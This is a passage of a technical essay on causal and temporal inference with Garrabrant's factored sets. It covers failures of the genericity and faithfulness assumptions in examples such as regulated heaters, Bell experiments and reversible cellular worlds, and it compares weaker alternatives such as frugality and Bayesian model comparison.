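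As with the earlier cancelling effects, the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. Weinberger, following Zhang and Spirtes, calls such a failure undetectable. Data from more varied weather won't reveal it either, because T and R remain independent no matter how often nights freeze.

To describe the true mechanism as a factored set, we need four factors:

- T itself
- whether the heater comes on if the night is freezing
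- whether the room gets too cold if the night is mild
- whether the room gets too cold if the night is freezing and the heater is off.

The history of H contains the first two factors and the history of R contains all four, so H is strictly before R. T and R share the factor T, which makes their independence accidental.

An analyst who assumes genericity lists T and R as orthogonal. The table has no other non-trivial independence, and the database has a model. Its factors are T, R and a bit that decides whether the heater is on when the night is freezing and the room is warm enough. The analyst therefore notices nothing wrong but draws at least two false conclusions:

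- R is strictly before T xor R. T and R have exactly the same joint probabilities as X and V in the running example, so Garrabrant's proof applies. In the true mechanism, R and T xor R have the same history.
- H is not before R. T and H are dependent, so they share a factor, and that factor can't be in the history of R if T and R are orthogonal. In the true mechanism, H is strictly before R.

The analyst does avoid the graph method's claim that R comes before H. Suppose the room gets too cold only when two hidden bits, F and G, are both 1, and the heater can come on only if the night is freezing and G = 0. With suitable probabilities and one more bit for the heater, this model also reproduces the table. F is in the history of R but not in that of H, so R does not come before H in this model.

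The independence in this example requires that (1 − q)c = m, where q is the chance that the heater comes on during a freezing night, c is the chance that an unheated room gets too cold then, and m is the chance that the room gets too cold on a mild night. If the insulation deteriorates and c rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the independence disappears unless q rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A householder who adjusts the heater until freezing nights cause no more complaints than mild ones will make that change. Pearl's defence fails in this house because q is not autonomous. As Weinberger's reply implies, data from houses that nobody regulates would reveal the dependence, but an analyst with records from one regulated house doesn't have them.

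Suppose instead that a controller compensates exactly on every occasion. The heater comes on exactly when the night is freezing, so H = T, and R = T xor H xor N, where N is an independent bit for everything else that affects the room. T and H cancel, so R = N. In a graph with arrows from T to H, from H to R and from T to R, the independence of T and R violates faithfulness. In a factored set with factors T and N, the history of R is {N}, so T and R are orthogonal and stay independent whatever probabilities the factors have. The genericity assumption holds because, for Garrabrant, R is the same variable as N, however many mechanisms lie between the weather and the room.

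So regulation threatens genericity when it balances averages, as the first heater does, but not when it removes the influence on each occasion. Some of Andersen's examples may be of the latter kind. If a sealed slug's internal saltiness doesn't respond to the water around it, the two are orthogonal while the slug is sealed, even though a graph of the whole mechanism would connect them. The same holds for selection if only animals whose heating and cooling match exactly survive. Running then has no effect on body temperature among the survivors, and the two can be orthogonal given survival. If the match is only approximate, a weak dependence remains and the problem of near misses returns.

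### Bell experiments

Changing the parameters of a heater or an organism can show that an independence is accidental. Some experiments in quantum physics produce independences that are accidental in every factored-set model, but nobody knows how to disturb them.

In a Bell experiment, a source prepares two particles together and sends them to distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses one of two measurements, its setting, and records one of two outcomes. Call the settings S₁ and S₂ and the outcomes O₁ and O₂. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, list the independences that such experiments produce:

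- the two settings are independent
- each outcome is independent of the distant setting, given the local setting.

The second is called no-signalling, because without it someone could send a message to the other laboratory by changing a setting. Apart from special cases, these are the only independences. The outcomes can be strongly correlated, and for some quantum states they violate Bell's inequality, a limit on the correlations that any shared but local cause could produce.

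Wood and Spekkens show that a causal graph can reproduce these violations only if its parameters are fine-tuned, which means that some observed independence is accidental. For example, if a setting affects the distant outcome faster than light, the parameters must have exactly the values that hide the influence, so that no one can use it to send a message. Fine-tuning is also needed if a hidden cause influences both a setting and the distant outcome, or if influences run backwards in time without causal loops. Their theorem concerns graphs, but a similar result for factored sets follows from the definitions.

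Take any factored-set model of the experiment and assume genericity.

1. The two kinds of independence together imply that the pair (S₁, O₁) is independent of S₂, and that the pair (S₂, O₂) is independent of S₁. Each pair is itself a variable on the outcomes, so genericity covers it.
2. The histories of S₁ and O₁ therefore share no factor with the history of S₂, and the histories of S₂ and O₂ share none with the history of S₁.
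3. Let Λ stand for all the factors that are in neither setting's history. Then O₁ depends only on Λ and the factors behind S₁, and O₂ depends only on Λ and the factors behind S₂.
4. The factors are independent of one another, so

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = Σ P(λ) · P(o₁ | s₁, λ) · P(o₂ | s₂, λ),

where the sum runs over the values λ of Λ.

The two outcomes can still share factors in Λ, which is how they become correlated. But this formula is a local hidden-variable model, with Λ as the hidden variable. Λ is independent of the settings, and each laboratory's outcome depends only on Λ and what happens locally.

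Bell's inequality follows. In a version with bits, the laboratories try to produce equal outcomes unless both settings are 1, in which case they try to produce different ones. A plan fixes the outcome that each laboratory would give for each of its settings. It succeeds for the setting pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) only if all four of these outcomes are equal, and then it fails for (1, 1). A plan therefore succeeds for at most three of the four pairs. Choosing randomly among plans can't raise this limit, so a local hidden-variable model succeeds at most 75% of the time when all four pairs are equally common. Quantum mechanics allows about 85%.

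Every factored-set model that reproduces a table with a success rate above 75% therefore has an accidental independence, so the genericity assumption is false whichever model is true. In the earlier examples, the assumption was false of one mechanism but true of another that gave the same table.

The database of independences doesn't reveal this. Wood and Spekkens point out that correlations that satisfy Bell's inequality have the same independences as correlations that violate it, so algorithms that use only independences can't tell them apart. This is still typically true when the database includes every variable on the sixteen outcomes. The tables that obey no-signalling with independent settings form a single family, and those with a local hidden-variable model form a part of it with the same dimension. Any independence that doesn't hold throughout the family is an equation that fails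 almost everywhere in it, both inside and outside the local part. A typical Bell-violating table therefore gives the same database as a typical local one. That database has a model, with the two settings and Λ as factors, so it passes the analyst's check.

The conflict appears only in the probabilities, because no product distribution on any model of the database reproduces the table. Garrabrant's 2021 definition of a model doesn't include probabilities, so an analyst using it would miss the conflict, but one using the later definition could discover that the genericity assumption had failed.

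The measure-zero argument gives the wrong answer in this case. For any fixed factored set, the product distributions that obey no-signalling by accident have zero volume. But quantum mechanics guarantees no-signalling for every state and every choice of measurements, so an experimenter who varies either will see the same independences each time. These independences look perfectly stable by Pearl's informal standard, although no classical causal model makes them stable.

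One response is to give up the modelling framework and keep the ban on fine-tuning. Wood and Spekkens derive their conclusion from two assumptions, that correlations have causal explanations of the usual kind and that independences don't come from fine-tuning, and Bell violations show only that the two can't both hold. One could likewise say that factored sets with independent factors are the wrong tool for entangled particles. This restriction would be reasonable, since Bell violations need careful preparation and are not a likely source of error in medical or economic data. But then the genericity assumption can't rest on a general claim about which probabilities occur in nature, because in at least one well-tested part of physics they always fall in a set of measure zero.

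## Deterministic relations and deterministic worlds

Determinism causes two problems for temporal inference. Graph methods have trouble when one variable is a function of others, as the temperature of a gas is a function of its particles' energies. Garrabrant's method, which uses factored sets, handles that case well but has more difficulty with a world in which chance fixes the initial state and exact laws fix everything afterwards, because the analyst then has to work out from probabilities alone which state came first.

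### Four variables that no graph fits

A deterministic relation doesn't always make faithfulness fail. The graph X → Y ← V is faithful to the running example even though Y is an exact function of X and V (Y = X xor V).

Now add a fourth variable, W, which is the pair (X, Y). It has four values, one for each outcome. Any two of the four variables are independent given some set of the others:

| Pair | Independent given | Reason |
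|---|---|---|
| X and V | nothing | they are separate draws |
| X and Y | W | W determines X and Y |
| Y and V | W | W determines Y and V |
| X and W | Y and V | Y and V determine X and W |
| Y and W | X and V | X and V determine Y and W |
| V and W | X and Y | X and Y determine V and W |

If an arrow joins two variables in a graph, no set can d-separate them, because the path consisting of that arrow has no variable in the middle to block it. In a faithful graph, every independence is a d-separation, so none of the six pairs can have an arrow. The only graph left has no arrows, and in it X and Y are independent. They are not independent in the running example, so no graph on these four variables is faithful.

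A different argument needs only X, V and W, and it still works if the list contains more variables or the graph contains hidden causes. X and W are dependent, and so are V and W, so a faithful graph must have an open path between each pair. Joining these paths at W gives a path between X and V. If both arrows at the join point into W, this path is open conditional on W. Otherwise, it is open without conditioning on anything. Faithfulness would therefore require X and V to be dependent either conditional on W or unconditionally, but they are independent in both cases.

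The argument applies to any two independent variables that are not constant, with W as the pair. So if a distribution has even one such independence, no graph over all the variables definable on the outcomes is faithful to it. This supports Garrabrant's complaint that Pearl's method can't treat all variables alike.

In practice, the conclusions become arbitrary. The PC algorithm, a widely used search for causal graphs, first connects every pair of variables. It then tests whether each pair is independent given sets of variables still connected to one of the two, and removes the connection if it finds an independence. Given the exact probabilities of X, Y, V and W, the original version ends with W connected to two of the bits and the third bit isolated, and which bit is isolated depends only on the order of the tests. A later version, designed to remove this dependence on order, deletes all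 the connections.

The measure-zero theorem for graphs doesn't help here. For any graph that can produce this distribution, the parameters lie in the exceptional set of zero volume. This happens without any tuning because W is defined as a function of X and Y, which forces its conditional probabilities given X and Y to be exactly 0 or 1.

An analyst who uses graphs can leave W off the list without losing anything in this example. The problem is harder to avoid when the variables of interest are functions of the recorded ones. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an image, where the recorded variables are pixels and the causes of interest are the positions of objects.

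### Functions in a factored set

The factored set with factors X and V gets all six independences right. Once W is known, only one outcome is left, so every variable is constant and has an empty history. X and Y are therefore orthogonal given W. They are not orthogonal without W, because they share the factor X. The last three lines of the table work like the second, since each conditioning set leaves only one outcome.

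The factored set also implies exactly the independences found in the data. With these factors, accidental independences occur only if X or V is fair or constant, and neither is. The genericity assumption therefore holds for this distribution, even though it covers more variables than faithfulness does and no graph on the four variables is faithful to the distribution.

A graph expresses "W is the pair (X, Y)" through conditional probabilities, which must then be 0 or 1. In a factored set, the relation is instead part of how W partitions the elements, so it doesn't restrict the factor probabilities.

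A factored set can express a deterministic relation as an orthogonality. Garrabrant proves that X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when Y determines X. A variable shares no factor with itself only if its history is empty, and the history of X given Y is empty exactly when X is constant for each value of Y. For example, the proof that X comes before Y starts from the fact that Y and V together determine X or, in the database's terms, that X is orthogonal to itself given the pair (Y, V).

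If one variable is a function of another, every factor in its history is also in the other's history. A variable is therefore never strictly after another variable that determines it, which may seem odd. W is a function of X and Y, and X is a function of W. X is strictly before W, but Y and W have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other.

### The intersection rule

Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule of d-separation called intersection to show why graphs fail in such cases. The simplest form of the rule is that if R is separated from M given A, and from A given M, then R is separated from the pair (M, A).

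Let M be a list of random numbers, A their average, and R = A + N a noisy measurement of the average, where the noise N is independent of M. R and M are independent given A, because the individual numbers provide no further information about R once the average is known. R and A are also independent given M, because M determines A. The intersection rule would then imply that R is independent of M and A together, which is false because R measures A. The natural graph, M → A → R, does not imply the second independence, because M doesn't block the arrow from A to R.

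We can model this as a factored set whose factors are N and the individual numbers, supposing that the numbers are independent of one another. Given M, the average has an empty history. Given A, the history of M contains only factors for the numbers, and the history of R contains only N. With nothing given, the histories of R and A overlap. Orthogonality therefore matches independence in all three cases.

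Statistical independence obeys intersection when every combination of values has positive probability. When one variable is a function of others, some combinations are always impossible (numbers that are all below 5 can't have an average of 5), so intersection can fail. Garrabrant therefore proves four standard rules of independence, plus composition, for conditional orthogonality, but leaves out intersection.

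Garrabrant and colleagues compare statistical independence, d-separation and orthogonality on all six rules. Independence obeys the four standard rules but does not, in general, obey intersection or composition. D-separation obeys all six, so it differs from independence on two rules. Orthogonality differs from independence only in that it obeys composition.

### What the factored space paper proves

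Garrabrant and colleagues claim that factored sets are more expressive than graphs. They prove half of this by constructing a factored set from any graph. If the graph is a perfect map of a distribution, the factored set is too, with respect to the same variables.

Their counterexample for the other half is less convincing. It has one factor, with values 0, 1 and 2, and a second variable that records whether the first is above 0. The second variable is independent of itself given the first, and no graph can separate a node from itself by conditioning on a different node. But people who use graphs normally consider only sets of variables that don't overlap. Under that convention, a graph with an arrow from the first variable to the second represents this distribution perfectly well. The list X, Y, V and W proves the claim without relying on a variable being independent of itself.

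Garrabrant and colleagues also say that even D-separation doesn't cover the example of the average. They don't show why, and the claim is surprising, because D-separation allows for functions and the average is a function of its parent in their graph. The running example shows a limitation of D-separation more clearly. In its graph, Y is a function of X and V, and W is a function of X and Y. X and W are independent given Y and V, but only because Y is the xor of X and V, so X can be recovered from Y and V. Most functions don't allow X to be recovered this way. D-separation leaves the functions unspecified, as Mayer points out, so it can't detect an independence that depends on a particular one.

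Other researchers keep using graphs and handle functions separately. Those who study causal abstraction, for instance, use one causal model for the detailed variables, another for the summary variables, and a transformation between the two. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the models are separate partly because a single graph can't hold both kinds of variable. Their alternative puts both kinds in one structure and gives a criterion for independence between levels.

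So the factored-set framework represents functions of variables better than an ordinary causal graph does, but an analyst who wants to find the structure from data must still assume genericity.

### Reversible laws

The Game of Life is deterministic, and its order agrees with clock time for suitable pairs of cells. But this example has a built-in direction, because many boards can lead to the same next board. The initial board determines the later ones but usually can't be recovered from them.

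Under a reversible rule, each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. The commenter cousin_it objected that in such a world the final state factors the set of possible histories just as well as the initial state does. Later cells are functions of the initial cells, but earlier cells are also functions of the final cells, so choosing the final cells as the factors can reverse the time order.

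Garrabrant replied with a world of two cells. The first never changes, and the second becomes the xor of the two at every step. If the cells start as X and V from the running example, the second cell becomes X xor V, which is Y, and then X xor Y, which is V again:

| Step | First cell | Second cell | Are the cells independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | V | yes |
| 1 | X | Y | no |
| 2 | X | V | yes |
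| 3 | X | Y | no |

The state at any single step fixes the whole sequence, so cousin_it is right that X and Y form a factorisation as good as X and V. But the probabilities distinguish the two factorisations, because the cells are independent at step 0 and dependent at step 1. An analyst who assumes genericity therefore takes X and V as the sources and correctly concludes that V, the second cell at step 0, is strictly before Y, the second cell at step 1.

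If both cells start as fair coins, they are independent at every step and no order can be inferred. A fair second cell is enough, since X and Y are then independent too and the full database has no model.

### Late states that come first

At step 2, the second cell is V again. As a partition of the possible histories, it is the same variable as the second cell at step 0, so it is also strictly before Y. The method therefore places the second cell at step 2 before the second cell at step 1, and does the same with the second cell at step 1,000.

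The genericity assumption holds here, because X and V are the independent sources and their probabilities are generic. The order differs from clock order, but it is correct by Garrabrant's definition, since he doesn't distinguish two variables with the same information content.

The same thing happens in every finite reversible world. After some number of steps T, every state returns to where it started, so each cell after T steps is the same variable as at the beginning. Suppose the method puts cell a at one step strictly before cell b at a later step. After enough multiples of T, a copy of cell a occurs later than b, and the method puts that copy before b as well. So the inferred order of cell states can't match the clock order across all steps unless it is empty.

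A natural reply is that T can be far longer than anyone will ever observe. A row of eight cells shows what happens before the return. The first cell never changes, and at each step every other cell becomes the xor of itself and its left neighbour. If the initial cells are the factors, the last cell has the following histories:

| Step | Initial cells in the history of cell 8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
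| 1 | 7, 8 |
| 2 | 6, 8 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 4, 8 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 7 | all eight |
| 8 | 8 |

From step 0 to step 7, the order of this cell's states never conflicts with clock time, but it leaves many pairs unordered. For example, step 1 is before step 3, but steps 3 and 4 are unordered. At step 8, everything returns to its starting state. So over a short enough period, the order can be reliable for the pairs it does order.

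### Mixing

The cells of a large world can become hard to distinguish from independent fair coins long before the world returns to its initial state. Each later cell combines many initial ones, and the xor of several biased bits is closer to fair than any one of them.

In the row of eight, suppose each cell starts as 1 with probability 0.25, independently of the others. After three steps, cell 5 is the xor of initial cells 2 to 5, and cell 8 is the xor of initial cells 5 to 8. Both depend on initial cell 5, so they are not orthogonal, but their correlation is only about 0.012. With 5,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.014, so an analyst would usually accept that they are independent. Each of the two cells has a correlation of about 0.06 with their xor, which the analyst would almost always detect.

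If the analyst has recorded only these two cells, exactly one pair of variables appears independent. The database has a model, and the analyst concludes that cell 5 is strictly before the xor of cells 5 and 8. Cell 5 is not in fact before the xor, because it depends on initial cell 5, which cancels out of the xor.

Further mixing usually destroys the order instead of creating a false one. The xor of twenty such initial cells is 1 with probability within one in a million of 1/2. Let L be a cell this close to fair, and let A be any other varying bit that appears independent of it. Then A also appears independent of A xor L, although L and A xor L together determine A. This violates composition, so a single well-mixed cell can leave the whole database without a model.

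A reversible rule still preserves the information about the initial state, because it only moves probabilities from one complete state to another. With the exact probability of every complete state and enough computing power, an analyst could look for the hidden independent bits. But a hundred two-valued cells have about 10³⁰ complete states, and any realistic sample would reveal only how small groups of cells behave. The mixing hides the dependence in those small groups.

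So even if the initial probabilities come from a smooth distribution, the dynamics will produce many near-coincidences. An analyst who observes a system long after it started has good reason to distrust apparent independences between its parts.

### A world with no uncertainty

If the initial state is also certain, then one complete history has probability 1. Every variable then has a single certain value and is independent of everything, including itself.

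In a deterministic world, an analyst who assumes genericity would list every variable as orthogonal to itself. The factored set with a single element satisfies that database, and no variable in it is strictly before another. The method therefore gives no temporal order for a single run of the Game of Life on a known board, even though each step determines the next.

The assumption holds for this one-element model but not for the factored set whose factors are the initial cells, where histories grow over time. To recover those histories, the analyst needs variation, for example from many runs with different initial boards.

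The variation could also come from degrees of belief, since a reasoner can be uncertain about the result of a fixed calculation before doing it. Garrabrant hoped to order mathematical statements in this way, but four equally likely outcomes were the obstacle.

### Independent initial conditions in physics

A similar question arises in physics. Gas released in one corner of a room spreads out and doesn't gather there again, although the laws that govern its molecules allow it to. Physicists usually explain this by assuming a special initial state.

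Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference*, give one precise version of such an assumption. They measure the complexity K(s) of a state s by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They postulate that the initial state s is typically independent of the dynamical law D, meaning that knowing D doesn't make the shortest program for s any shorter.

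If D is reversible, this implies that complexity can't fall between the initial state and a later state D(s). Up to a small constant,

K(s) = K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s)).

The first step is the postulate. The second holds because anyone who knows D can compute either state from the other. The last holds because extra information never makes the shortest description longer. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf interpret K as a kind of entropy, so their postulate gives a version of the rule that entropy doesn't decrease.

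Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf's assumption applies to a single state, so it can give a direction even to a world with no uncertainty, where factored sets can't. However, no algorithm can compute K in general. The assumption also requires a different kind of independence. The factors in a factored set are independent of one another, whereas Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf only require the initial state as a whole to be unrelated to the law, so its parts can be closely related. For instance, the cells could all start as copies of one another.

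Both approaches fail to identify the direction of time when the initial state is already fully disordered. In the two-cell world, cells that start as fair coins remain fair coins. A state of maximum complexity cannot become more complex, so the inequality no longer distinguishes earlier from later.

The postulate is most like genericity when Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf apply it to causes and effects, assuming that the distribution of a cause contains no information about how the effect depends on it. The reversed medical test violates this assumption, because someone who knew how the test behaved, and that the coincidence held, could have calculated the infection rate. Genericity also rules out the reversed test, but the postulate rules it out because the coincidence ties the cause to the mechanism that produces the effect.

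Both approaches assume that the variables are independent at the beginning, and neither derives the direction of time from reversible laws. If the two-cell world had started with the dependent cells X and Y and ended one step later with the independent cells X and V, Garrabrant's method would have put V, the second cell's final value, before Y, its initial value. Such a start is possible, but it requires the two cells to be correlated in exactly the way that the next step undoes. The assumption that such starts are rare is plausible for dice thrown in separate rooms, which have had no chance to become correlated. It is much less plausible for parts of a system that have interacted for a long time before anyone records their state.

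## Weaker assumptions that might replace genericity

When genericity fails, the analyst may infer no order, as with the median splits of height and age, or a false one, as in the reversed medical test. A weaker assumption could help with the first problem but can't solve the second, because the reversed test produces the same table as separate draws of X and V. A rule that uses only the table must treat both cases alike, so it either puts X before Y in both or gives no order even when X and V are separate.

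### Symmetry as a second source of independence

Garrabrant suggests adding symmetries. In the interview with Filan, he sketches a structure with a factored set and a group of symmetries, which can swap two factors or two values of one factor. The structure allows only the product distributions that these swaps leave unchanged. His example is strings of five bits. Without symmetries, the bits have five free probabilities. If the symmetries can swap any two bits, all five must have the same probability of being 1, which leaves one free probability. If they can also swap 0 and 1, that probability must be 1/2.

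A coin's fairness would then no longer count as a coincidence. In the noisy line example, X is a fair toss, V is whether the line flipped it, and Y is the result received. If the factors are X and V, and a symmetry swaps the values of X, only the probability of V can vary. Y and V are independent whatever that probability is, so the structure forces every independence in the table.

The drawback is that Y and V are now independent even though V is in both histories. In the discussion below MIRI's transcript of the talk, Garrabrant accepts that he could no longer rely on the fundamental theorem. He would keep the word "orthogonality" for variables that share no factor, but orthogonality would then explain only some independences and be harder to infer. He thinks a version of the theorem might hold for the wider structure, but he told Filan he wasn't sure what inference with it would look like.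 He has only sketched this extension, though he said it was the one he would most likely work on himself.

The drawback is greater than Garrabrant suggests if the analyst still requires an order to hold in every model. Suppose a single roll of a fair fifty-sided die determines the outcome in the running example. If 28 sides give 00, 7 give 01, 3 give 10 and 12 give 11, the die reproduces the table exactly. With a symmetry that allows any two sides to be swapped, the fair distribution is the only one possible, so X and V must be independent. But the die is the only factor, so no variable is strictly before another. A large enough die can do this for any table of fractions, and every database that has a model fits some table of fractions. The analyst would therefore never infer a strict order from symmetric factored sets without some reason to prefer one model to another.

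### Weakened faithfulness for graphs

Researchers who use graphs have split faithfulness into parts. Adjacency faithfulness requires that two variables joined by an arrow be dependent, whatever other variables one conditions on. Orientation faithfulness covers the independences used to identify colliders. Zhang and Spirtes showed that if adjacency faithfulness holds, any failure of orientation faithfulness is detectable from the data, so an analyst can assume adjacency faithfulness and test orientation faithfulness.

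This does not help with the false orders described earlier. If V is on the list in the reversed medical test, the true graph has an arrow from Y to X and arrows from both into V. X and V are joined by an arrow but are independent, which violates adjacency faithfulness. The first heater also violates it, because the weather directly affects the room but is independent of it.

Alexander Marx, Arthur Gretton and Joris Mooij propose a weaker condition, 2-adjacency faithfulness, in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*. It allows a variable's dependence on its neighbours to appear only when two of them are considered together. In their example, Y is the xor of two fair coins, and noise flips the result with probability p. Any two of the three bits are independent, but all three are 1 with probability p/4. Full independence would require 1/8, so the three bits are jointly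 dependent unless p = 1/2.

An analyst can infer that one variable in such a triple has the other two as parents if, as Marx, Gretton and Mooij assume, each pair remains dependent given the third variable and any others on the list. Causal graphs have no loops, so at least one of the three variables, say Z, does not cause either of the others. If one of those two were not a parent of Z, the Markov condition would make it independent of Z given the third variable and Z's parents, which would contradict the assumption.

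The triple alone doesn't show which variable has the role of Z. Marx, Gretton and Mooij give a rule that can sometimes identify it when the triple belongs to a larger graph. They also adapt an existing algorithm to find the variables most closely connected to a given one, and prove that it works without full faithfulness. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends the idea beyond pairs.

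One could try something similar with factored sets by leaving out of the database every independence that takes part in a violation of composition. A pair of variables is itself a variable on the outcomes, so this rule would cover larger groups too. It keeps the independence of X and V in the running example and drops both independences in the height and age case. But it would also drop true orthogonalities that involve fair coins, including that of X and V on the noisy line. Someone would still have to prove that the remaining entries always have a model.

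### Frugality

*The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (2018), by Malcolm Forster, Garvesh Raskutti, Reuben Stern and Weinberger, proposes a different replacement for faithfulness. Its frugality assumption is that the true graph has as few arrows as the Markov condition allows. Marx, Gretton and Mooij conjecture that this is slightly weaker than their own condition. Frugality makes the search harder, because finding the sparsest graph can mean considering every ordering of the variables, and ten variables have more than 3.6 million orderings.

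A still weaker condition, SGS-minimality, requires only that removing any arrow from the true graph breaks the Markov condition. This isn't enough for the running example, because it allows the graph with arrows from Y to X, from Y to V and from X to V, which satisfies the Markov condition and needs all three arrows to do so. Frugality rules this graph out because X → Y ← V has only two arrows.

Frugality has no standard version for factored sets, but counting free probabilities instead of arrows gives an idea of how one might work. Suppose the true model is among those that reproduce the table with the fewest free probabilities, and infer an order only if all of these models share it. Four outcomes with positive probability require at least four elements. A model with two free probabilities can provide them only if it has two bits as factors and one element for each outcome. The two bits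 must then be an independent pair from X, Y and V:

| Table | Factors of the models with two free probabilities | Strict order they share |
|---|---|---|
| running example | X and V | X and V before Y |
| height and age | X and V, or Y and V | none |
| four equally likely outcomes | any two of X, Y and V | none |

The one-factor model and the reversed medical test both have three free probabilities, more than the model with factors X and V, so the rule selects the latter. For height and age, two models tie for the fewest free probabilities but imply different orders. The rule therefore gives no order in this case, where genericity leads to a contradiction.

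The difference matters more when the table contains other variables. Suppose an analyst combines the running example with the heights and ages of an unrelated group of people, which gives sixteen outcomes. Under genericity, the median splits then also prevent the analyst from inferring the order of X and Y. A frugal model of these outcomes has four binary factors and one element per outcome. Each probability in the combined table occurs exactly twice, and the eight different values are enough to identify three of the factors: X, V, and whether a person's height and age fall in different halves. The fourth factor can be height, age or one of many other fair bits, so 128 models are equally frugal. All of them put X strictly before Y, but no order between height and age holds in all of them.

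Frugality still gives a false order when a simpler false model happens to fit. The first heater has four free probabilities, but the earlier false model, in which the weather and the room are separate factors, reproduces the same table with three.

Counting free probabilities also fails if the analyst allows symmetries. The fifty-sided die has no free probabilities, so it would rank above every other model. The count would have to include the information needed to specify which sides give which outcome.

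### Bayesian comparison of models

The frugal rule requires a model to reproduce the probabilities exactly, but X and V are almost never exactly independent in a finite sample. Bayesian comparison avoids this problem because it scores each model by the probability it gives the observed data, averaged over the possible values of the model's free probabilities.

A model with an extra free probability fits at least as well at its best values, but it also puts prior weight on values that turn out to be wrong. With n observations, the data narrow a probability to a range of width about 1/√n. Only about that fraction of the prior weight falls within the range, so each extra free probability lowers the probability the model gives the data by a factor of roughly √n. At 10,000 observations, this rule of thumb gives the simpler model an advantage of about 100 to 1.

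The exact figure depends on the prior. Suppose 10,000 observations match the running example exactly, and that each model treats all values of its free probabilities as equally likely. The advantage of the model with factors X and V is then:

| Rival model | Advantage of the model with factors X and V |
|---|---|
| one weighted four-sided die | about 36 to 1 |
| X first, then Y with a separate error rate for each value of X | about 46 to 1 |
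| Y first, then X with a separate error rate for each value of Y | about 51 to 1 |

With 100 observations, these figures would be only about a tenth as large.

An analyst can combine this evidence with other knowledge. A doctor might think it a thousand times more likely that infections precede test results than the reverse. Even if the infection rate were exactly 38%, the coincidence would outweigh that confidence only after nearly four million patients. Garrabrant's database cannot represent such knowledge, because an independence is either in it or not.

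Given enough data, Bayesian comparison can also find the right order when variables are only slightly dependent, as X and V are at an infection rate of 40%. Suppose the sample proportions match the true ones and the two orders have equal prior probability. With 1,000 patients, the evidence favours the wrong order by about 10 to 1. With 10,000, it favours the right order by a little over 2 to 1, and with 20,000 by about 200 to 1.

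Each rival loses because its prior spreads smoothly over its free probabilities, so these figures still rely on a version of the measure-zero argument's second premise. If the analyst knew that a householder had adjusted the heater until the effects balanced, the prior for that mechanism should be concentrated on balanced values, and the simpler model would lose most of its advantage. The analyst therefore has to say how likely accidents are under each mechanism, instead of declaring them impossible.

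Hidden structure complicates the comparison, though this isn't always a problem. The model where X is the xor of two hidden bits, A and B, has three free probabilities, but the data depend on A and B only through X. With uniform priors, the simpler model's advantage levels off at about 1.1 to 1 as the sample grows. X is strictly before Y in both models, so the inferred order doesn't depend on which one is chosen. A general method would need a prior over all factored sets and all functions from their elements to the outcomes, which Garrabrant's paper doesn't provide.

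### Algorithmic independence of mechanisms

A smooth prior gives zero probability to any particular value, even 1/2. Filan points out that a reasoner that is a computer can output only countably many probabilities, so strict general position would exclude every probability it could assign.

In *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals* (2013), Jan Lemeire and Dominik Janzing treat each variable's probabilities given its parents as a separate mechanism. They assume that knowing one mechanism doesn't help to shorten the description of another. This allows a mechanism to be as simple as a fair coin or an exact function, but excludes unexplained relations between mechanisms. To justify the assumption, they use a prior that gives positive probability to every parameter value with a finite description and favours shorter descriptions.

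The noisy line satisfies this assumption because the fairness of the toss and the line's 20% flip rate don't help to describe each other. Y and V are independent, which violates genericity but not this assumption, because the independence follows from the simplicity of a single mechanism. However, the reverse graph, in which Y is a fair coin and X is a copy with 20% errors, is just as simple. Both directions therefore satisfy the assumption, so it can't be used to infer which is correct.

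In the running example, the assumption does favour one direction. In the graph X → Y, the two probabilities that have to add up to 1 belong to the same mechanism, so the assumption allows this coincidence, although genericity doesn't. The assumption rejects the reverse graph, where the coincidence ties the infection rate to the behaviour of the test.

The assumption can still fail for regulated systems. It would rule out the true mechanism for the first heater because the householder has adjusted one part to suit another.

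The one-factor model is also difficult to exclude with factored sets. The obvious translation of the assumption would require that the probabilities of one factor contain no information about those of another. A model whose only factor is a weighted four-sided die meets this requirement automatically. The die's probabilities also have a short description, as the products obtained from 0.3 and 0.2. So neither the assumption nor a preference for short descriptions clearly favours the model with factors X and V. Without a reason to reject the die, the analyst can't infer a strict order.

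### Inferring order from dimension

Garrabrant's suggestion of inferring order from dimension does without independences, but it needs more than genericity, since the analyst must also treat other equations as non-accidental. To see what such an equation looks like, suppose there are three independent alarms, which ring with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A log records only whether none rang, exactly one rang and which one, or more than one rang:

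| Logged outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.504 |
| only the first | 0.056 |
| only the second | 0.126 |
| only the third | 0.216 |
| more than one | 0.098 |

This table has no non-trivial independences, conditional or unconditional, so Garrabrant's usual method gives no strict order. But distributions on five outcomes have four free probabilities and the alarms have only three, so the table must satisfy an extra equation. Write p₀ for the probability that no alarm rings and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities that only the first, second or third does. Then

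(p₀ + p₁)(p₀ + p₂)(p₀ + p₃) = p₀².

The first bracket is the probability that the second and third alarms stay silent, and the other two brackets are the corresponding probabilities for the other two pairs. The product of all three therefore includes each alarm's probability of silence twice, as p₀² does. With the numbers in the table, both sides equal about 0.254.

If the analyst takes this equation as evidence of three separate alarms, it implies an order between two variables visible in the log. Whether the first or second alarm rang depends on two of the three factors, and whether any alarm rang depends on all three, so the first variable is strictly before the second.

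A single five-sided die could produce the same table, but only if its probabilities satisfied the equation by accident. The measure-zero argument makes this improbable for an exact equation. With a finite sample, however, an ordinary die might nearly satisfy one of many possible equations. There are 126,000 functions from the eight combinations of three bits onto five outcomes, and each imposes at least one equation. Many of these functions differ only by a relabelling of the bits, but a large number of equations remains.

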